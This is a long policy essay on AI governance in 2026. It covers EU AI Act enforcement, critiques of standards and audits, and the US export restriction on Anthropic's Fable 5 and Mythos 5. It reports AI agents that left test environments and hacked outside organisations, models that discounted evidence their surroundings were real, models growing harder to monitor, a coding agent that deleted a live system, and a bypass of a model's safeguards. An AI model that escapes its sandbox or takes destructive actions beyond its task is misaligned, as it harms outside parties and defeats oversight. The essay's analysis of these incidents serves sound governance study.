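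Suppose a woman who was turned down for a job suspects that the employer's software discriminates against women. Once the high-risk duties apply, in December 2027, she can complain to the national authority. The authority can demand the provider's documentation and training data and, if these are not enough, the source code. If the software breaks the rules, the provider gets at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can ban the software in its own country and notify the other member states. Unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months, authorities throughout the EU must act against the software too.

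One competent authority can therefore protect applicants in 27 countries, but a provider may escape attention if the authority that receives the complaint has no one who can read the code. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. For smaller companies, the lower figure in each pair applies.

American state penalties are much smaller. In California, only the attorney general can sue under Senate Bill 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which most of the law's duties apply, that is 0.2% of that revenue. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Texas gives a company 60 days to fix a problem before the state attorney general can sue, and the fines then range from $10,000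 to $200,000 per violation, with more for each day a violation continues. California's law does not provide for removing a model from the market, so the publicity from a lawsuit may worry a large developer more than the fine.

### Models that left their tests

The first serious test of European enforcement began before the enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had left its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). By 9 September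 Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found fault with both the company's setup and its models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

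The companies have since changed some of their practices without being ordered to by the Commission. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI said the same month that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR had earlier found gaps in that monitoring.

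These incidents tested standards, risk assessment and monitoring bodies, as well as the enforcers. No harmonised standard set out how to isolate a model during a test. The code of practice required OpenAI and Anthropic to assess the risk of losing control of a model, but a risk assessment is little help if somebody connects the test to the internet by mistake. Outside monitors mostly learned of the break-ins from the companies.

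Reporting worked better. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. California's reporting duty might not have applied, because it covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody can still be a useful warning, so California's definition seems too narrow.

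### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them, but said other developers had not received requests because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they deal with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

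By 9 October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. At its special meeting on the incidents, the Scientific Panel also discussed whether people can still monitor the newest models and whether AI might soon improve itself, according to the European Commission.

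In November the Commission asked for more details of the incidents and the companies' response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That question extends the inquiry beyond the break-ins. A developer can fix a misconfigured test fairly quickly, but if it can no longer tell what its models are doing, the next test may go wrong without anyone noticing.

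Both companies have replied, but their replies are not public. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

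Four months after its powers began, the Commission was therefore still using the mildest of them. It had not restricted a model, imposed a fine or required either company to change anything. Four months is not long for a complicated investigation, and the Commission needs answers before it can decide what to order. But the leading developers released several new models in that time, so a slow investigation may end with findings about models that few people still use.

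### Whether the Act covers a test

The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. This may give OpenAI and Anthropic a good defence, because their incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told Euronews in October that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers.

Article 55 provides a reasonable answer. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also ends when a model reaches the market, so it would not obviously protect a test of a model that customers could already use. The Commission's case is probably stronger for released models than for unreleased ones.

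Another clause excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the research exemption, but it may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach the real world, but Anthropic meant its models to stay in a simulation, so a court might not accept that such a trial had taken place.

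OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's first one also came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to issue fines. A company could argue that the Commission cannot use that power to punish earlier conduct. That argument would not help with a failure that continued after 2 August, or with a misleading answer to the Commission's questions.

Even if the Commission wins on these points, it has to choose a suitable remedy. The harm came from tests, so requiring better isolation of test environments would address the problem more directly than withdrawing a model from sale, which would not stop its developer from testing it. But under Article 93 the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so it would have to carry out an evaluation first.

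Testers evaluating a model could find out whether it tends to leave a simulated environment, but not who connected that environment to the internet or why nobody noticed. To learn that, the AI Office would need the companies' logs and interviews with the people who ran the tests. McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

### How hard to push

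Just before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to neglect dangers that had not yet produced a visible warning.

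In November, a second open letter went to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code, and wanted the Commission to follow up its questions with its other powers if necessary, up to withdrawal and fines. They also asked the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board, and argued that these measures would benefit European companies.

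The letter's most useful request is for the means to check what developers declare. The most demanding duties rely on companies' own statements about matters such as computing power and test results. For a standard type of language model, a common estimate of the operations used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × amount of training text

Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A company that trained a model with 200 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens would have used about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it had really used 10 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Inspectors with access to the model can count its weights, but to check the amount of text, they need training records or the data centre's bills. This matters mainly for companies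 near the threshold, because the biggest developers are far above it. Inspectors face the same difficulty when a company reports how many of its tests went wrong.

The Commission has so far preferred cooperation. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. There are good reasons to start this way. Companies know things about their models that an inspector might not think to ask about, and they share them more readily if they do not expect every admission to be used as evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins themselves. If they are the first to be fined, a less open rival may decide to keep quiet about its own. And if the Commission lost its first case because of the research exemption, its later threats would be less credible.

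The Commission also has a political reason for caution. After it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction, although officials would find it hard to defend dropping a well-founded safety case for that reason.

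But the Commission has already tried cooperation, and the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate. The Commission can also enforce the law by starting with an evaluation instead of a fine. An evaluation would produce evidence that neither side has now and show other developers that the AI Office is prepared to use its access. The Commission could reward honest disclosure with a lower fine, or none, and save its heaviest penalties for companies that conceal incidents or give false answers. The case for moving on to evaluations seems strong, but the case for immediate fines is weaker until the Commission has settled which tests the Act covers. The EU insists that the law is powerful enough because it can lead to massive fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), but developers will take this more seriously once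 they have seen the AI Office test a model.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Touzet put the number working on enforcement at only about 35. If the safety team did nothing but supervise the dozen or so companies with frontier safety frameworks, it would have about three people for each. They would have to understand the company's models, check its risk assessments, read its replies and, if necessary, repeat its tests. AISI, which has no rules to enforce, already had more than twice as many technical staff in 2025.

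The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. McNeil describes them as a new team that would begin monitoring companies, but Soares reports that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 people worked on safety, there would be about six people for each of the dozen companies. Salaries may be a bigger obstacle than the number of posts, because developers want to hire the same people who can evaluate an advanced model.

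Outside help can make up some of the difference. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission and has been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can also appoint Scientific Panel members, without a separate selection procedure, to evaluate a model, or choose other experts through an open call.

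Finding independent experts could still be difficult. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contract with a developer in at least the previous twelve months. This is sensible, but many of the best evaluators have recently worked with developers, because until August that was usually the only way to get access to an unreleased model. METR's agreement with Anthropic might count against it, for example, even though few outsiders know more about the company's models. The AI Office will need evaluators of its own if it wants people who are both independent and experienced.

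## The argument that these instruments leave control where it was

Even a fully staffed AI Office would supervise models that others had decided to build. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main stage of training its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely. The delay was probably sensible, but Anthropic chose it and could decide when to start again. Critics of standards, risk assessments and monitoring bodies think these instruments don't reach such decisions.

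### The steps of the argument

The criticism comes in several versions, and most of them rest on something like this:

1. The instruments take a developer's decision to build a model as given.
2. They regulate how the developer behaves, and do not change who owns the model or who may use it.
3. They rely on information that the developer holds.
4. The same companies therefore keep control of the most advanced systems.
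5. Those companies also gain official approval, which makes their position harder to challenge.
6. A few companies should not have this much control.

Only the last line is a value judgement. The others are factual claims or inferences from them, and someone could accept all of those lines and still prefer private control to the alternatives.

The claim about the decision to build is accurate for now. Developers of the most advanced models have to notify the European Commission, publish frameworks and report incidents, but neither the AI Act nor California's law requires a licence to start training. Kaminski makes a closely related objection, that risk regulation assumes people will use a technology. The claim is less accurate about sales, because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

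The instruments do leave ownership unchanged, since a company could follow every AI standard without giving up any chips. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% in early 2026, and write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The claim that the instruments leave access unchanged is weaker, because an order to restrict a model's availability is a decision about who may use it, though the Commission has not yet issued such an order.

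*Nobody's Blueprint* (Kim, 2026) compares what governments know about AI with what they knew about the early internet. American government agencies funded the internet's first network and set its protocols, so officials understood the technology they later had to govern. But industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024. Kim adds that the developers don't fully understand their models' capabilities either, so an inspector with complete access to a company's files would still have a lot to learn about what its models can do.

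Even if these claims are all true, it doesn't follow that the companies keep control. A drug regulator owns no drugs and relies on trials that manufacturers pay for, yet it can keep a medicine off the market. The argument holds only if nobody outside the companies can refuse them permission.

The claim about official approval fits hiring software better than the most advanced models. A seller of hiring software can assess its own product and put a CE marking on it, but developers of the most advanced models gain no presumption of conformity by following the EU's code of practice. Approval can also be informal. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and supported NIST's voluntary framework instead. This is a clear case of a lobbyist using a mild instrument to argue against a stronger one, although Congress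 might not have passed the stronger one anyway.

Officials may also be making a choice about values when they decide what to approve, as the disagreements over fairness standards showed. *Regulatory Markets*, a legal article on AI governance, describes many of the choices in regulating AI as "deeply value-laden".

### Critics of corporate concentration

The AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, gave the most detailed version of the case in 2023. It argued that audits, impact assessments and rules on access to data regulate procedure. They require a company to inspect, document and disclose, but seldom forbid anything, so a large company can treat them as a cost of doing business. It also argued that they use up political energy that could go into structural remedies.

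The institute also objected that these methods leave much of the work of finding harm to researchers and affected communities, who have the least money, and let companies decide who gets access. In 2021, for example, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) argues that nobody can meaningfully hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of the largest firms. Amba Kak, the institute's co-executive director, wants rules that address the business model, which she considers the root cause, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). She has come to doubt that government policy can work unless people build power from below, as she explains in the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry,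 AI activists rethink their strategy*.

But the AI Now Institute does not reject all inspection. It contrasted broad audits with narrower investigations in which officials looked for a breach of a clear legal standard, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms. At the UK's AI summit in 2023, Amba Kak, the institute's executive director, said that developers should not release AI systems widely until they had shown they had dealt with the risks (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). In September 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, pointed in *Nature* to independent oversight and meaningful penalties in industries such as aviation and banking. So the institute's objection is mostly to checks that carry no power to refuse a system.

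### Researchers on extreme concentration of power

Stead and Hobbs are concerned with a more extreme outcome, which they define as AI giving a single actor or small group enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that others can no longer contest or reverse. To meet this definition, the actor must gain the power, use it against the majority, and entrench it.

Entrenchment distinguishes their concern from ordinary monopoly. A dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If loyal AI systems did their jobs, that check would disappear, as it would for a chief executive who no longer needed senior staff.

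A well-run risk assessment could make this outcome easier to reach, because it might confirm that a model will reliably obey an owner who wants to seize power. But one route Stead and Hobbs list is to give an AI system a specific loyalty. A testing institute might be able to detect that, so the instruments would be of some use here.

### People who fear losing control of the systems

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to UnHerd (2026), the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. People who favour prohibition object to standards because a well-documented model might still escape human control. Bollinger and colleagues give the more general reason that risk-based regulation assumes people can foresee the harm, and rules that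 improve with experience assume people can recover from it.

Some developers now want limits too. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Amodei suggested that the US government could have authority to block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If Congress adopted his proposal, developers would no longer be the only ones deciding whether to build a model.

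### Why the remedies conflict

These groups agree that the present instruments are too weak, but some of their remedies would work against each other.

| Group | What it fears | What it tends to want | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of corporate concentration | A few companies dominate the economy and public life | Firm prohibitions, competition policy, limits on business models | More competition could mean more developers racing to build dangerous systems |
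| Researchers on extreme power concentration | A company or government takes power that nobody can contest | Checks on whoever controls AI, including the state | A strong regulator might itself become too powerful |
| People who fear losing control of the systems | Nobody can direct or halt advanced AI | A ban, or strict limits on what anyone may build | Limits could protect the companies that already lead |

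The groups also disagree about whom to believe. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, reads the executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute sees the industry's calls for regulation as companies' attempts to set their own standards. Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable, but a company can exaggerate a risk for commercial reasons and still be right that the risk exists.

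Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 gives further grounds for suspicion. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls it self-serving. Quoting Politico, he notes that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A government would struggle to prove that such a disaster was imminent before anyone had used the model.

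David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes the charge of regulatory capture from the opposite direction. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposals and small developers can't. Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion a year and 40% at one earning $50 million. But legislators can exempt small developers, as California largely did with its $500 million revenue threshold. The drawback of an exemption is that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

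### The governance inversion hypothesis

In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026), a lecturer at a Swiss business school, goes further than most critics and suggests that more regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI than it had before. He argues that, under some conditions, an organisation's formal governance, meaning its committees, policies and reporting systems, grows while its actual ability to change or stop an AI system shrinks.

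He proposes four ways this could happen. Take a bank that uses AI to decide on loans:

- **Authority fragments.** Compliance, legal, data and technology teams each get part of the responsibility, and nobody clearly has the power to switch the system off.
- **Governance becomes symbolic.** The bank sets up an ethics committee that can advise but not veto.
- **Control moves outside.** The bank buys its model and its compliance tools from suppliers, which can update them without the bank fully understanding the changes.
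- **Intervention slows down.** Staff who notice a fault have to wait for several approvals, or hesitate because they fear liability.

Each of these is plausible, but Frimpong collects no data. He combines older theories of organisations with writing on AI governance, and derives six propositions for others to test. The evidence he cites most often is an earlier study he wrote with a colleague, which found that many AI governance roles were advisory and poorly established. That finding shows that governance was weak, but not that regulation weakened it.

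Some of the propositions also have problems. In one, the cause is reliance on outside suppliers, but a bank might buy a model simply because it can't build one. Regulation is a cause only on the further claim that complex rules push organisations towards outside tools. Another proposition is that organisations with extensive formal governance and little real authority will experience inversion. This would be hard to prove wrong, because inversion is more or less defined as that combination.

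Another possible explanation is that organisations with the riskiest AI attract the most rules, so that heavy regulation and poor control appear together without one causing the other. Bollinger and colleagues describe a different cause, which is that people check an AI agent less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. In one of their examples, from December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

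The timing is also a problem for Frimpong's argument, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. One of those duties addresses his concern directly by requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could still appoint someone with a title and no real power, but it would be breaking the rule.

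A fair test would measure how long organisations take to stop a faulty system before and after a new rule, and compare the change with that in similar organisations the rule doesn't cover. If the average rose from two hours to nine at banks under the rule but stayed at two hours at similar banks outside it, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. Frimpong himself proposes an index to measure the gap between formal governance and control.

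Even if he is right, his paper gives limited support to the wider criticism. It is about organisations that use AI, whereas the wider criticism is about the companies that develop the most advanced models, and those companies usually have the technical access that a bank lacks. He also wants more regulation, with regulators checking whether somebody has the power to halt a system and demanding more openness from suppliers.

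### Permission to sell

Defenders of the instruments reply that conditions on market access are a form of control, because a government that can decide when a technology may reach the public doesn't need to own it. Kim gives the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter food systems, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety, without trying to compete with biotechnology companies.

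Her example works better for Europe, where developers need authorisation, than for the United States, which relied more on existing product laws and voluntary consultation. It also shows that governments can set conditions for entering a market without preventing concentration in it. Governments gained a say over which crops farmers could plant, but a handful of companies now dominate the world's commercial seed market.

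Aviation is a stronger case. An aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before it carries passengers, and even a prototype needs permission for test flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX, and it did not fully understand a change to the flight-control software. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

This supports the critics' point about information, since the regulator depended on what the manufacturer told it. But regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the Federal Aviation Administration also capped production of the aircraft at 38 a month, a limit it kept until October 2025. During that time, Boeing's shareholders still owned the factories but couldn't choose to build more.

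AI has no equivalent of the permit for test flights. The European rules apply mainly once a model is on the market, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. A model can also be valuable to its developer without going on sale, especially if it speeds up the developer's own research. A condition on sales gives a government less influence over such a company than over an aircraft maker, which needs customers.

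### Measurement before control

A second reply is that an authority can't govern what it can't measure. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, gives an example from her work as an AI auditor. A university's chatbot was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but it had started opening students' personal records. Engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but nobody made an official record. August learned of it only because the university had voluntarily hired her.

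August wants developers to register their most advanced models before deployment and report incidents by a legal deadline. She also wants independent auditors to inspect test environments as well as released products. She doesn't ask anyone to slow down, because she thinks no company or country can risk stopping first. Her proposals would give regulators the facts they need to decide when to intervene, but not the power to do so. Someone who fears that the next model is too dangerous to build would therefore find them insufficient.

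Bank supervision shows how much that power matters. American supervisors can examine a bank's records whenever they choose, and they keep permanent teams for the largest banks. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies is similar. But supervisors knew about the problems at Silicon Valley Bank and still let them grow. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that its staff hadn't acted forcefully enough.

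Once depositors began rushing to withdraw their money, however, regulators closed and took over the bank within about a day, leaving its shareholders with almost nothing. No current AI law gives a regulator comparable authority over a failing developer. Banking is also the best counterexample to the claim that regulation never affects who owns a company, because a bank's owners keep it only as long as it meets the conditions of its licence.

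OpenAI said in September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body of their own, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Two weeks later, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Finance has inspired opposite proposals about who should write the rules. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that the industry write binding safety rules under government oversight, a model long used in financial regulation. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026) would give industry bodies only a narrow role alongside public regulators.

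In the United States, most brokers that deal with the public must join a private organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules and can fine members or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The White House accord is voluntary, so it lacks the compulsory membership that gives the financial body its authority.

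LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns of a similar problem with private auditors, who have a conflict of interest when the developers they certify choose them. Credit rating agencies had this conflict before the 2008 crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. LawAI would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. This could work well for moderate losses. But an insurer that owes at most $5 billion loses the same amount in a $500 billion catastrophe as in a $5 billion one, so it has little financial reason to worry about the difference.

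### Modest rules that grew

Another defence of the current instruments is that they build institutions that can later hold stronger powers. AI companies now have most of the expertise in the safety of advanced AI. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, would help to move this expertise outside the companies by creating a market for independent verification. Engineers, auditors and eventually insurers could then make a career of checking AI models without working for a developer.

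American drug regulation developed in roughly this way. A 1906 law banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines but let companies sell new ones without approval. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The law didn't forbid selling an untested, poisonous medicine, so officials had to seize the product for a labelling offence. The company had called it an "elixir", which implied it contained alcohol. But the government already had the inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles.

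The following year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A drug could still go on sale if officials raised no objection in time. The power to object was modest, but it was enough for Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, to keep thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking for more data. After the drug caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for approval before selling them.

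This history weakens the case for AI Now's fear that mild rules displace strong ones. The labelling law came first, and Congress later gave the agency that enforced it the power to refuse. But this took more than half a century, and Congress acted only after people had died. Building codes followed a similar path. *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* recounts that builders largely certified their own work until disasters such as the 1911 Triangle factory fire, which killed 146 people.

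Learning from disasters is a poor plan for a technology whose worst failure might be irreversible. Modest rules also don't always get stronger over time. New York removed the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases from its AI law before the law took effect, and the EU postponed its main protections for job applicants. Institutions built by mild laws probably make strong laws easier to adopt, but someone still has to win the political argument for them.

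### Wider access and misuse

One possible response to concentration is to give more people access to the most advanced models, for example by publishing the weights. The objection is that wider access also lets more people misuse them, and once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can reliably screen requests or ban an abusive user.

Medicine has partly solved this problem by separating the right to make a product from the right to use it. When a patent expires, other manufacturers can apply to sell the same drug. This has increased competition, and generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. Patients still need a doctor's prescription for the more dangerous drugs.

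The same separation would be difficult with downloaded weights, because whoever has the model also has the means to run it. It might work on supervised servers. Several licensed companies could run the same model and compete for customers, each with a duty to check its customers' identities. This would reduce one developer's control over access, but the data centres would keep their present owners and the licensing authority would have a great deal of power. An article in Just Security proposes oversight boards and civil society groups that are independent of both governments and companies, which someone worried about an overly powerful state might reasonably prefer.

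### The premise in dispute

Aircraft makers, drug companies and banks all follow standards, assess their own risks and admit inspectors. These companies are mostly in private hands, and regulators depend on them for much of their information. Yet few people would say that Boeing alone controls whether its aircraft fly. These instruments can therefore regulate a company's conduct and rely on its information without leaving control entirely with the company.

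The main difference is in the first premise. An aircraft maker or drug company needs outside permission before it puts the public at risk, and a bank needs a licence to take deposits. Rao (2026) reports in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that one of the so-called godfathers of AI has argued for treating AI the same way as medicine or aviation. Critics who object to private ownership itself would want more. For the others, the dispute is over whether a developer may go ahead until an authority proves its model dangerous, or must wait until it has convinced the authority that the model is safe.

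## Powers that decide who may use a model

American developers don't need a licence to release an AI model. On 12 June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which were already on the market. The company shut both models off for everyone.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to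 officials.

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The letter covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both products that evening.

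| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic shuts both off |
| 23 June | An American customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
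| 30 June | The department lifts the restriction |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported the partial exemption in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the selected organisations and of Anthropic. To get the rest of the restriction lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private, so the next company has little guidance on what it would have to offer.

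### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government published neither the letter nor a description of a specific threat. Its general concern was that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic "for hours" to cooperate. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. Another reason may have been a single-source report, mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

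By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but so did every other model Anthropic tried. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

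If Anthropic is right, the order denied Chinese hackers very little, because they could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models in its comparison, so officials with the Amazon report could repeat the test. A stronger objection is that the comparison covers only the examples in that report. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and officials could reasonably fear that somebody would develop a minor bypass into a serious one.

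Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controlling. On the incremental-risk approach, a government asks whether the model adds substantially to what an adversary can already do. On the capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it. Anthropic's defence relies on the incremental approach. Hoefer thinks the capability-based one is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every rival model can do. But almost every leading model has some sensitive capability, so officials who applied this approach consistently would have to restrict nearly all of them. In June, officials did not say which approach they were using.

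### An export law applied to an online service

Export controls normally work through published rules. The Commerce Department lists an item, and companies then need a licence to send it to certain countries. In urgent cases, the department can instead write privately to tell one company that a particular activity requires a licence. It has used these "is-informed" letters fairly often to stop chips from reaching specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic directive as unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

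The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter, both of which have problems. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

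- **The model as technology.** The act covers information that is necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify that item.
- **Access as an export.** Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, and a user abroad only sends questions and receives answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote access to cloud software as outside its export rules. Congress has been considering a bill to give it this power, which suggests that it didn't already have it.
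- **The worldwide reach.** The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for an accountant in Toronto as well.

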